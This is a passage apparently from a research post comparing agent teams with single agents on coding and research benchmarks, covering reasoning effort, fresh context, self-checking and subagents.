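Adding a team produced a statistically significant gain only for GPT-6 Sol at medium effort, which improved by 7.3 points. Raising that model's reasoning effort helped even more than adding a team, but it cost more and took three times as long.

### What carries over to research

When a team of agents built a Lua interpreter, most of the tests that the team failed but a single agent passed needed a shared component that no agent on the team had provided. Coding results like this probably understate the value of teams for research because, as LangChain pointed out, reading is easier to divide among agents than writing.

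The finding about fresh context should also apply to research agents, since they too can get stuck on one lead, and clearing an agent's context doesn't require a team. But the coding agents kept their code and notes, while MiroThinker-1.7 restarts with only the question, so the finding may not apply to a full restart.

Self-checking is harder to transfer to research because a research agent has no original program to compare its work with. Lyu and colleagues tested a single agent on four tasks that came with only a written specification. When they told it to check every example in the specification, its score fell on all four. Telling a research agent to check its work may therefore do little unless the agent can compare its answer with something independent, such as a second source.

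The shrinking benefit of subagents may not carry over to search. On BrowseComp, the stronger Claude Mythos 5 gained slightly more from working in a team than Opus 4.8 did. The budgets weren't equal, but the result suggests that a stronger model can still benefit from extra searches, even after it has learned to check its own code.
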